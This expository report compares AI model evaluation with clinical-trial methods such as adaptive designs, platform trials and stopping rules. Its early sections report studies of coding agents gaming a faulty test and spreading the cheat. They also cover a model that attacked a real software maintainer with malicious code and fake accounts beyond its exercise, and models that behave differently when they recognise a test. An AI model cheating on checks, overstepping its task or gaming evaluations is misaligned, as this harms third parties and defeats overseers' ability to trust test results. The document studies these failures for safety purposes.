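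Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, and the share of harmful requests that it fully carried out rose from about 6% to about 32%. That model is now obsolete, but the problem has been reported in others. In its *State of AI Security* report (2025), the technology company Cisco said that versions of Meta's Llama 2 specialized in medicine, finance and law were more than 22 times as likely to give a harmful answer as the original. Llama 2 is also from 2023, so the exact ratio is weak evidence about current models.

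Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data so that a model never learns it, but later fine-tuning may undo this protection. In October 2026, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that such filtering was effective in open-weight models that work with proteins, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning."

When customers fine-tune a model on the developer's computers, the developer can test the result before the customers use it. If the developer releases the weights, it may never learn that a new version exists. Whoever fine-tunes the model could run the tests, but a hospital that adapts a model to summarize its records would check the summaries and have little reason to ask the model unrelated questions, such as ones about ruling the world.

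### New instructions and tools around the same weights

Customers usually use a model's weights as part of a system that also includes instructions, tools, filters and often a record of earlier work. Anthropic sells one set of weights as two products. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. Testing one product does not fully measure the risks of the other.

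Much smaller differences, such as one added sentence, can matter. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems that included a wrong test, which every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade code written merely to satisfy the tests and required agents to report a task they could not complete. When agents working alone also read a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. In teams that did not receive the sentence and had no earlier work to look at, only 4 of 68 agents cheated. Working alone rather than in a team is unlikely to explain the gap, because only 7% of lone agents had cheated in an earlier experiment without the sentence.

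The effect of an instruction also depends on the model. In another of Vaid's experiments, all the agents saw that a teammate had cheated successfully, and some also saw a note admitting that the test was faulty. The note cut cheating from 86% to 44% in GPT-4.1 but only from 95% to 81% in GPT-5.6 Luna. A customer who wrote such a note for the first model and then switched to the second would lose most of the benefit.

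Changes to settings and rules can add up too. In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) studied an agent that decides whether two drug products are bioequivalent, a question a drug maker may have to answer after changing a formulation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the agent's developer and, in each of ten rounds, proposed a new setting or decision rule intended to let the agent detect more truly equivalent products or handle more studies without human help.

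When every proposal went into use unchecked, the agent's Type I error rate reached 9.8%, nearly double the 5% target. The rate reached 18.3% for a second agent, which decided whether to launch new features in a shopping app. Sun and colleagues estimated these rates by running the agents' decision rules directly, without calling a language model, so the increases came from the rules and settings rather than from any change in weights.

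Testing each part separately does not solve the problem. Sun and colleagues describe two statistical tests that each have an error rate near 5%. An agent that tries the second whenever the first fails has an error rate of 5.87%, because it gets another chance to be wrong. The GPT-4o update had the same weakness on a larger scale, since OpenAI had tested its component changes one by one.

A customer's system can also change when the model inside it changes, even if the customer keeps all their own software fixed. Sun and colleagues cite an earlier test of an agent with a target error rate of 10%. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.5 with the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 raised its estimated error rate from 8.2% to 78% on one benchmark. Both models are old, but few current customers would notice such a failure without a test designed to find it, because the agent would still answer every time.

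### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid's main experiments tested what happens when agents can see one another's work. Each agent could open a file listing the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. The system automatically labeled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one, and as rejected if it did not. Of the agents that saw only honest work, 4% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat, although both groups had the same weights and instructions.

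Agents probably copied the cheat partly because they took its label as permission, and they often cited the label in their written reasoning. The cheat also probably gave them a method, since it was the only code in the file that passed. Rejecting a cheat but leaving it visible was not enough to stop it from spreading. Agents cheated less when the same code was labeled as rejected, but most still copied it. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway.

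Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors without any labels. One agent in each network cheated by design. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the final share of cheating agents was 12%.

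These results may not generalize far. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The habit also faded in some conditions. A fresh agent that received only an earlier agent's notes cheated on a new problem 39% of the time if the earlier agent had seen a cheat and 32% if it had not. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

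Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* considers the break-in at Hugging Face, in which agents shared information on an unapproved message board. Bad behavior seems to have spread through the group, but the agents that found the board had probably been looking for ways to cheat already. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decided which agents saw a cheat.

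In a typical drug trial, one patient's recovery does not affect the next patient's, so 256 patients provide 256 separate pieces of evidence. The same number of connected agents provides less evidence because their outcomes are correlated. A standard correction divides the number of participants by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the group size and *ρ* is the correlation between members' outcomes. For a group of 256 with a correlation of only 0.05, the divisor is 13.75, so the network provides about as much evidence as 19 independent agents. A confidence interval calculated without this correction would be much too narrow.

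A larger sample of isolated agents would only give a more precise estimate of how agents behave alone. Vaccine researchers face a similar problem and sometimes randomize whole villages instead of individuals. A developer could test whole teams of agents, but it would need many teams. Vaid found more cheating in networks with randomly arranged links (34%) than in tightly clustered ones (26%). The experiment included more than 9,000 agent sessions but only 12 networks, so it had little statistical power to determine whether the difference was real.

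### Models that recognize a test

Unlike drugs, some regulated products have been able to detect when they were being tested. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. European regulators later added tests on public roads. A language model can learn to detect tests even if no one intended it to.

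A model can also make the reverse mistake and treat real people as part of a test. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet and the model's cyber safeguards turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

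Mythos 5 had written that the people it was targeting were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack by replaying the incident in a simulator without internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. It still continued the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

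The model's answers to questions predicted its actions poorly. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning," because its invalid arguments about the maintainer always supported a conclusion that let it continue the task. A safety test consisting only of questions could miss such a problem.

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and none for Claude Opus 5.5. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often, so the researchers could not tell how much of the decline came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of the test.

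Recognizing the simulation can also make a model look worse than it would be in use. GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might have been more careful with a real project. The attacks were still outside the scope of its task, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behavior as important evidence even when a model says that nothing is real.

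*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, reports a more direct experiment. It used a task on which Claude models had often cheated and compared results with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Adding the line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only fell from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a developer could not safely compare the two versions by running the same test on both. With the line, Fable 5.2 would appear to cheat less than a seventh as often as Fable 5.1, but without it, Fable 5.2 cheats more than half as often.

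Developers now report on this problem in system cards, which describe their tests of a model. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5, for example, says that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models. For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, investigators used tools that inspect the model's internal activity as well as its words. An automated judge then scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

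The main objection from cheema is that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behavior, so readers can't correct the other results for it. If a thermometer always reads two degrees low, a doctor can add two degrees, but knowing only that it is wrong 43% of the time is much less useful.

Incidents outside its planned tests have already led Anthropic to revise its conclusions about risk. In several of its own cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found behavior it considered more serious than the forms described in its earlier system cards. In September 2026, the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, a change Anthropic attributed to increased uncertainty after the incidents.

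### Which trial assumptions each change breaks

The table compares each source of change with the assumptions that let a drug regulator apply trial results to later use. It also shows who can know about each change, since a regulator can require new tests only after somebody reports it.

| Source of change | Assumptions it breaks | Who can know about it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's updates | The product stays the same. Serious harms show within the follow-up, since a new version may arrive before slow harms appear. | The developer, though it may misjudge the size of the change |
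| Fine-tuning by others | The product stays the same. Its use is stated. | Whoever does the fine-tuning, and the developer if this happens on its computers |
| New instructions, tools and software | The product stays the same. Its use is stated. The people and tasks in the test resemble those in later use. | Usually the customer who builds the system |
| Contact with other models | One participant's treatment does not affect another's outcome. | Possibly nobody, unless someone keeps and reads the agents' shared records |

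The remaining assumption is that the product does not react to being tested. A model that recognizes tests violates this assumption. It also makes the other failures harder to repair, because a changed model that is tested again may recognize the new test and pass without having become any safer.

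## What adaptive trials allow to change

An adaptive trial can be changed while it runs, based on the data collected so far. Researchers might enroll more patients than they first planned or drop one of three doses. These changes almost always leave the treatment itself the same, which limits their use for a product that keeps changing.

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and companies agree on common guidelines, endorsed a draft guideline on adaptive trials, E20, in June 2025. The American version is FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). E20 was still a draft a year later. The Swiss regulator's notice about ICH's June 2026 assembly, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, lists only one final guideline, which concerns good clinical practice. Until ICH finishes E20, regional guidance still applies. In the United States,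 that guidance is FDA's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019).

The FDA's 2019 guidance and E20 define adaptive designs in much the same way. The FDA's definition refers to "prospectively planned modifications," according to ACRP's *FDA Offers Guidance on Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2019), and E20 requires researchers to write the possible changes into the protocol before the trial begins. A change that a committee proposes after an unexpected result does not meet either definition.

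### Planning ahead and limiting who sees the results

The plan for an adaptive trial has to cover when researchers will look at the data, what they may change, the rule they expect to follow and how they will analyze the final results. Without a plan, they could keep altering a trial of a useless drug until chance produced a good result. ICH generally prefers statistical methods that stay valid if researchers depart from the expected rule. They might have good reason to depart from a rule that considered only effectiveness if, for example, two doses worked equally well but the higher one caused an unexpected side effect.

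The other shared requirement is keeping interim results secret. If doctors learn halfway through that a drug looks weak, they may enroll different patients or try less hard to keep them in the study, and no calculation can correct for that. E20 therefore recommends that only an independent monitoring committee and a separate group of statisticians see the interim results for each treatment. The sponsor should normally receive only the committee's recommendation.

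Even a new enrollment target can reveal a trial's interim result. If the target is calculated from the interim effect, anyone who knows the formula can work out the effect from the target. ICH suggests allowing only a few possible targets, or keeping the formula in a confidential document. Developers of AI models don't separate the people who see test results from the people who run the test. When OpenAI A/B tested the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the same company trained the model, read the results and decided whether to launch.

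### The main adaptations

**Sample size.** Researchers may find that an assumption behind their enrollment target was wrong. Suppose a trial aims to detect a 5-point difference in blood pressure and assumes that patients' results have a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 12 points. It needs about 91 people per group for 80% power. If the true standard deviation is 16, that enrollment gives only about 56% power, and the trial needs about 161 people per group. Statisticians can discover this without knowing who took the drug, because the spread of all the results together is almost the same as the spread within each group. In many trials, they can still use the ordinary analysis after changing the sample size. In some non-inferiority trials, doing so can raise the Type I error rate, according to E20. This is awkward for software updates, for which a non-inferiority test is the natural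 choice.

Basing the new sample size on the interim treatment effect is riskier, and the ordinary analysis can then more than double the Type I error rate. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the weight of each stage in advance. Each stage yields a z-score, which measures how far its result lies from no effect. With equal weights, the final score is the sum of the two divided by √2, so scores of 1.2 and 1.8 give 2.12, above the usual threshold of 1.96. The weights stay equal even if the researchers triple the size of the second stage. If the drug has no effect, the second score still averages zero whatever happened in the first stage, so the error rate stays at 5%. The drawback is that each patient in the enlarged stage counts for less.

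**Treatments.** A trial can start with two doses and a control group, then continue with the dose that looks better at the interim analysis. This choice biases the estimate of that dose's effect upward. If both doses really cure 60% of patients and 100 people take each, the better-looking dose will appear to cure nearly 63% on average, because the researchers chose it for its result. Adding another 100 patients on that dose and pooling the data still leaves an excess of about 1.4 percentage points. Special methods can reduce the bias and control the Type I error rate.

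AI developers can make the same mistake when they choose among versions of a model. If ten versions each have a true accuracy of 50% on a 500-question test, and their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 53% on average. A developer that picks this version should test it on new questions before reporting its accuracy.

**Allocation ratios.** Response-adaptive randomization gives new patients a higher chance of receiving whichever treatment has done better so far. It can spare some of them an inferior treatment, but it can also bias the results if recovery rates change over time for other reasons. Suppose a drug has no effect but looks slightly better than the control early on by chance. In the first period, 100 people take the drug and 100 are in the control group, and about half of each group recover. The trial then assigns 150 people to the drug and only 50 to the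 control group. General care has improved by then, so 70% of both groups recover. Over the whole trial, 62% of the people on the drug recover but only 57% of the controls, so the drug appears to work. Comparing patients within each period removes this error. E20 recommends changing the ratio only once or a few times and fixing the weight of each stage in advance.

In an adaptive trial, researchers can restrict later enrollment to a subgroup that seems to benefit, which is known as enrichment. If a drug raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in a subgroup that makes up 40% of patients, and does nothing for the rest, the average benefit is only 4 points. Detecting that average takes roughly six times as many participants as detecting the 10-point benefit in the subgroup alone. But a subgroup can look promising by chance, so researchers must name the candidate subgroups beforehand,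 have a biological reason or earlier results to support them, and adjust the final statistical test to account for the selection.

**Phases II and III.** A seamless trial selects a dose in its first stage, tests whether that dose works in its second, and includes patients from both stages in the final analysis. It needs fewer patients than two separate trials and avoids the pause between them. ICH considers this pause useful because researchers can use it to study the results and design a better second trial. In its draft guidance, ICH says that a seamless trial should not normally replace a proper comparison of doses, and that late-stage trials should make few adaptations. In comments that RAPS reported in February 2026, industry representatives replied that many of the draft's considerations apply equally to trials that do not adapt.

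### Borrowing earlier evidence with Bayesian methods

Bayesian methods combine the new data with a prior, which expresses what researchers believed before the trial. Suppose 70% of 200 adults recovered on a drug in an earlier trial, and researchers give those results a quarter of their full weight in a trial of 50 children. The adults then count as 50 patients, 35 of whom recovered. If 25 of the children recover, the combined estimate is 60%, compared with 50% from the children's data alone.

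FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), the agency's summary of its January draft guidance, lists this kind of borrowing as an example. The FDA considers the methods especially valuable for rare diseases and children, where few patients are available. Sponsors should specify the prior, the criteria for success and the simulations in advance, according to Healthcare Economist's *How does FDA recommend using Bayesian Statistics to inform Regulatory Decisionmaking* (2026). International agreement is weaker. The Bayesian section of E20 is marked "not fully harmonized," and sponsors who borrow data must also analyze the new trial on its own.

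A developer could use test results from an earlier model as a prior for the next one. This would reduce the testing needed when the two versions are alike, but the developer often does not know whether they are. If the new version were more deceptive, reassuring results from the old one would pull the estimate in the wrong direction, as the adults' results did in the example. The developer would need to set a rule beforehand for when to stop borrowing from earlier results.

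### RECOVERY, a trial that kept adding treatments

A platform trial compares several treatments with a shared control group, and investigators can add or drop treatments while it runs. RECOVERY, which the University of Oxford began in British hospitals in March 2020, tested treatments for people hospitalized with COVID-19. Its main outcome was death within 28 days. The table gives the RECOVERY group's published results for seven of the treatments, each compared with usual care alone.

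| Treatment | Enrollment | Patients on treatment / usual care | Deaths on treatment / usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dexamethasone | March–June 2020 | 2,104 / 4,321 | 23% / 26% |
| Lopinavir–ritonavir | March–June 2020 | 1,616 / 3,424 | 23% / 22% |
| Hydroxychloroquine | March–June 2020 | 1,561 / 3,155 | 27% / 25% |
| Azithromycin | April–November 2020 | 2,582 / 5,181 | 22% / 22% |
| Tocilizumab | April 2020–January 2021 | 2,022 / 2,094 | 31% / 35% |
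| Aspirin | November 2020–March 2021 | 7,351 / 7,541 | 17% / 17% |
| Baricitinib | February–December 2021 | 4,148 / 4,008 | 12% / 14% |

To add a treatment, the researchers amended the protocol instead of starting a new trial. The hospitals, the randomization system and the main outcome stayed the same. A computer randomly assigned each patient to one of the suitable treatments available at their hospital. Early in the trial, it assigned twice as many patients to usual care as to any single drug, and many of the usual-care patients served as controls for several drugs at once.

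The RECOVERY trial's steering committee chose a target of at least 2,000 patients on dexamethasone without knowing how well the drug was working. Enrollment in that group ended in June 2020, after it had passed the target. Dexamethasone reduced the death rate among patients on ventilators from 41% to 29%, with no benefit for those who did not need oxygen. Enrollment in the hydroxychloroquine group also ended in June because the drug had shown no benefit.

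Because RECOVERY ran for so long, comparing new treatments with its early controls would also have been misleading. In the baricitinib comparison, 12.4% of patients on the drug died, compared with 13.6% of those randomly assigned to usual care over the same months. Against the 25.7% death rate in dexamethasone's control group a year earlier, baricitinib would have appeared to halve deaths. But by 2021 many patients had been vaccinated, and about 95% of those in the baricitinib comparison were taking dexamethasone or a similar drug, which RECOVERY's earlier results had helped make part of usual care. Statisticians can sometimes use earlier controls by modeling the change over time, though they usually have to assume that it affected every group equally.

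E20's definition of an adaptation covers only changes based on the trial's own data, so it excludes adding a drug because of news from outside the trial. Comments the EMA collected on the E20 draft include a request to recognize platform trials explicitly. The FDA covers these trials in separate draft guidance on master protocols, which set common rules for testing several treatments or diseases. According to RAPS's *FDA revises master protocol guidance with new section on basket trials*, the agency has revised that draft to add advice on trials of one drug in several diseases.

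### When the treatment itself changes

Apart from early stopping, the adaptations in E20 change how many people enroll, who they are and which treatment they receive, but not the treatments themselves. A dose kept after an interim analysis is the same dose as before, so researchers can combine the data from both stages. For the same reason, RECOVERY reported the results for a new treatment separately.

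Trials are harder to interpret when the treatment changes. In the 2020 trials of the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine, some volunteers received half the intended first dose because of a problem with measuring one batch. The vaccine appeared to be 90% effective in this group and 62% effective in people who received two full doses. The combined figure of 70% was not accurate for either schedule. The difference between the groups may not have been caused by the lower dose, because they also differed in the time between doses.

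An update to a medical AI tool can cause the same problem. Suppose ordinary care detects 60% of cases of a disease, the tool's first version detects 70%, and its maker replaces it halfway through the trial with a version that detects 50%. The overall detection rate is then 60% both with and without the tool, so the tool appears to make no difference, even though the first version improved detection and the second worsened it. Under CONSORT-AI, a reporting standard from 2020, researchers should state which version they tested, whether it changed during the trial and why. Readers can then at least ask for separate results for each version, though splitting the data reduces statistical power.

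Researchers could instead decide at the outset to test the tool together with whatever updates its maker supplies. Randomization gives a valid estimate of this combined effect too. A hospital buying a subscription might well prefer that estimate, since the hospital will receive the updates anyway. However, the result reflects the updates released during the trial, and it predicts the effect of later ones only if they are similar.

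Some software changes itself by a fixed rule. HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to walk, uses an algorithm that Liao and colleagues described in 2020. Five times a day, the algorithm decides whether to send a suggestion, partly at random and partly based on what it has learned about the user, which it updates every night. Users receive different treatment from day to day, but the learning rule stays the same, so researchers can estimate its effect. A frontier developer has no comparable rule to test. Its staff decide what to put in the next update, and they may change their methods at the same time.

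### The FDA's real-time trials

On April 28, 2026, the FDA announced two trials that report results to the agency as they arise. AstraZeneca's TRAVERSE is a Phase II trial in mantle cell lymphoma, and Amgen's STREAM-SCLC is a Phase Ib trial in small cell lung cancer. Normally, hospitals send data to the sponsor, which analyzes them and submits the results later. In these trials, the agency and each company agreed in advance which signals to report immediately. By the announcement, the agency had received and checked signals from AstraZeneca's trial. According to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Plans to Speed Up Drug Trials With Real-Time Data, AI* (2026), the FDA will watch high-level signs of safety and effectiveness without collecting all individual patient data.

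The longer-term aim is "continuous" trials, with little or no gap between phases. The agency's chief AI officer said this could save "months, if not years." Schell wrote in *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup* in November 2026 that nobody had yet demonstrated a meaningful saving. The aim is also in some tension with E20, under which the gap gives researchers time to think. Faster reporting does not by itself make a trial adaptive, and the drug stays the same whether or not the trial is adaptive.

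The FDA also asked for comments on a wider pilot program, which was due to select participants in August. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* that almost 240 organizations and individuals responded, and several wanted to know what the program was for. BIO, a biotechnology trade group, could not tell whether the main goal was real-time reporting or wider use of AI. It also asked whether "real-time data" meant raw hospital records or data the sponsor had already checked. The distinction matters because a safety signal in raw data may disappear once someone corrects an error. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy thought three to six months was short for a useful pilot and cautioned that not every decision benefits from speed.

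PhRMA, which represents large drug companies, wants any AI tools the FDA uses in the pilot to be under documented change control, with a person reviewing their output before it influences a decision. An update to such a tool halfway through a trial could change which signals reach the agency even if nothing had changed in the patients.

### A platform trial for successive model versions

A developer could copy much of RECOVERY's structure. The current model would be the shared control, each proposed update would be added as a new group, and a computer would randomly assign users to the groups. A committee outside the company would see the results first. Versions that did worse would be dropped, and a successful one could become the new control, much as dexamethasone became part of usual care.

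Chatbot developers would have the advantage of scale. Suppose a harmful answer occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations with the current model and 2 of every 100,000 with the update. Detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 2.4 million independent conversations with each version. That is far beyond the size of any drug trial, but modest for a popular chatbot. The developer would still need a reliable way to recognize the harmful answers.

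ICH cautions that adaptive designs may be a poor choice when participants enroll quickly relative to the time an outcome takes to appear. A chatbot trial could fill every group within hours, long before anyone could see whether a more flattering version of the chatbot had made its users more dependent on it. The developer would have to deliberately slow enrollment for the interim analyses to be useful.

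The old version also has to remain in service. If the developer switches everyone to the update at once, it can only compare this month's users with last month's, and their tasks, habits and surrounding software may have changed. Keeping the old weights in storage, as Anthropic has promised to do for its publicly released models, lets testers repeat laboratory tests but does not provide a control group of current users. To get one, the developer has to pay to run both versions and leave the old one unchanged until the comparison ends.

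Random assignment is easiest in a developer's own chatbot, where the developer controls which version each account receives. Business customers often choose a particular version because their software depends on it, so the developer would need their agreement to assign them a version at random. Where agents or employees work together, the developer would have to assign whole teams or organizations to one version. A staged release to selected organizations can't replace randomization, because a security company that receives a model early will differ from later users in many ways besides the model. Once a developer has published the weights, it can't assign users to a version or ensure that the control group keeps using the old one.

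## Interim analyses and rules for stopping

An interim analysis is a look at the data before a trial is complete, which may lead to stopping the trial. It can protect patients from a harmful drug or get a good one to them sooner, but repeated looks make a misleading result more likely to occur by chance. A committee that can drop a treatment partway through a trial therefore needs to know how strong the evidence must be before it acts.

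### Why repeated looks mislead

Suppose a drug has no effect, and researchers test it at the 5% level after each fifth of the patients, stopping at the first significant result. The chance of a false positive is 14.2%, nearly three times the intended rate, according to SISCER's *Interim Monitoring*, the notes for a statistics course at the University of Washington. If every look used different patients, the chance would be 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 23%, but it is lower because each look includes all the earlier patients. With 20 looks the chance is about 25%, and with unlimited looks a false positive is certain eventually.

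Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial in which both groups had a true success rate of 30%. After 143 patients per group, 45 had succeeded in one group and 29 in the other, a gap of 11 percentage points. The p-value, the chance of a gap at least that large if the treatments are equal, was 0.042, so a naive researcher would have stopped the trial. By the end, the lead was still 16 successes, but the gap had shrunk to 4.5 percentage points and the p-value had risen to 0.21.

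### Boundaries for five looks

The remedy is to demand stronger evidence at each look, so that the chance of a false positive at any of them adds up to 5%. Divide the patients into five equal batches, and let *X*<sub>1</sub> to *X*<sub>5</sub> be the z-scores of the separate batches. If the drug has no effect, these are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After *k* batches, the combined z-score is

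*Z*<sub>*k*</sub> = (*X*<sub>1</sub> + … + *X*<sub>*k*</sub>) / √*k*.

In 1977 Stuart Pocock proposed using the same threshold for *Z*<sub>*k*</sub> at every look. A computer can find the value that gives a total error of 5%, which for five looks is 2.413 instead of 1.96. Two years later, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a fixed threshold for the running sum *X*<sub>1</sub> + … + *X*<sub>*k*</sub>. For five looks it is 4.562. Dividing by √*k* gives the threshold for *Z*<sub>*k*</sub>, which falls from 4.562 at the first look to 2.040 at the fifth.

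The table applies both rules to the earlier trial with 400 people in each group, where a single analysis at the end required a gap of nearly 7 percentage points.

| Look | Patients per group | Pocock: z-score (p-value) | Gap needed | O'Brien-Fleming: z-score (p-value) | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 2.41 (0.016) | 19 points | 4.56 (0.000005) | 35 points |
| 2 | 160 | 2.41 (0.016) | 13 points | 3.23 (0.0013) | 18 points |
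| 3 | 240 | 2.41 (0.016) | 11 points | 2.63 (0.008) | 12 points |
| 4 | 320 | 2.41 (0.016) | 9.3 points | 2.28 (0.023) | 8.8 points |
| 5 | 400 | 2.41 (0.016) | 8.4 points | 2.04 (0.041) | 7.1 points |

Pocock's rule, which he later recommended against, makes it easier to stop early but harder to succeed at the end. A trial that finished with a gap of 8 points would fail, although it would have passed comfortably without interim analyses. Researchers need more patients to keep the same power. In one of SISCER's examples, with four looks, a trial that would otherwise need 165 patients per group needs 168 under O'Brien-Fleming and 195 under Pocock.

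### Alpha spending

Both rules assume that researchers fix the number of looks in advance and space them evenly. Real committees meet when their members are free, and patients do not fall ill on schedule. In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed alpha spending, which divides the permitted Type I error among successive looks according to how much of the planned information has arrived. If *t* is that fraction and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a common choice for a total error of 5% is

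α(*t*) = 4 [1 − Φ(2.2414 / √*t*)].

SISCER works through a trial that will end after 200 deaths. The first look comes at the 58th death, when *t* is 0.29 and the formula lets the researchers spend 0.006%. This gives a z-score threshold of 4.00. By the 110th death they may have spent 0.5% in total, and software calculates a threshold of 2.81 after accounting for the first look. They can spend the rest at the end, where the threshold is 1.97, barely above the usual 1.96.

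With alpha spending, researchers can add or move an interim analysis, provided the results so far do not influence the timing. They also need an estimate of the total information the trial will collect. A drug trial has this estimate because its funder must pay for a definite number of patients. A model on general release has no planned number of users, so its developer cannot say what fraction of the evidence has arrived.

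### Stopping for futility or harm

A trial can also stop because it has little chance of succeeding. Statisticians often measure this with conditional power, the chance of a significant final result given the data so far and an assumption about the remaining patients. Suppose a trial with 80% power has reached its halfway point with a z-score of only 0.5. If the drug works as well as the researchers hoped, the trial has a 39% chance of success. If the remaining patients respond like the earlier ones, the chance is 4%. Committees commonly consider stopping when conditional power is below 10% or 20%, so the choice of assumption can determine whether the trial stops.

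Ciolino and colleagues cite SHINE, a trial of intensive glucose control after a stroke. The trial stopped for futility after enrolling 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients, with good outcomes in 20.5% of the intensive group and 21.6% of the standard group. Stopping for futility increases the chance of abandoning a useful drug without increasing the chance of approving a useless one.

Committees often stop a trial for harm on weaker evidence than they would require to stop it for benefit. Doctors need convincing proof before they adopt a new drug, but a patient has good reason to leave a trial once the drug looks more likely to kill than to cure. A committee might allow a one-sided error rate of 5% for harm and 2.5% for benefit, which correspond to z-score thresholds of 1.64 and 1.96 if there are no interim looks. Someone running a model rollout could make the same distinction, because wrongly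 pausing an update usually does less harm than wrongly continuing it.

### What a monitoring committee sees and decides

A data monitoring committee typically has three to nine outside experts, including doctors, one or two statisticians and an ethicist. It meets once or twice a year, according to SISCER, and reviews enrollment, missing data, adverse events and the main outcome in each treatment group. The committee then recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial. The sponsor makes the final decision but almost always accepts the recommendation.

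Crossing a boundary does not usually oblige the committee to stop the trial. Ciolino and colleagues advise considering it alongside everything else about the trial. A committee might continue past a boundary for benefit because a side effect needs more study, or stop before reaching a boundary for harm because several weaker signs point to harm.

### CAST and the heart drugs that killed

People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die if their hearts produce many extra beats. In the 1980s, doctors increasingly gave such patients encainide and flecainide, which suppress the extra beats and which the FDA had approved for serious rhythm disorders. Most doctors expected the drugs to save lives, and some thought it unethical to withhold them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients in June 1987 to test whether the drugs did save lives. It also tested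 a third drug, moricizine, and was planned to include 4,400 patients who had all already responded to one of the drugs.

The investigators in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial proposed to test only for benefit. The monitoring board asked for a stricter test of benefit and added an equally strict advisory boundary for harm, though it did not expect to need one (DeMets and Friedman, *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*).

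In September 1988 the board saw its first results, with the groups labeled only X and Y. There had been 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients in one group and 19 among 571 in the other. These were about 5% of the deaths the trial expected, and the board decided to wait regardless of which group was on the drugs, without asking which it was. If it had applied its boundary for harm that day, the result would have crossed it. But a later search of the clinics found ten more deaths that had already happened, seven of them in the group that had looked safer. The corrected count of 10 against 22 would not have crossed the boundary.

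The coordinating center kept tallying the deaths each month and warned the sponsor in January 1989 that the gap between the groups had widened. In March the board learned that the group with more deaths was taking the active drugs. When it met in April, the z-score was −3.22, past the boundary of −2.97. By then, 56 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of their placebo controls. The board recommended stopping both drugs. It told the sponsor the same day, the investigators the next day, and regulators and the public soon afterwards, because many people outside the trial were taking the drugs. Once all the reports were in, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

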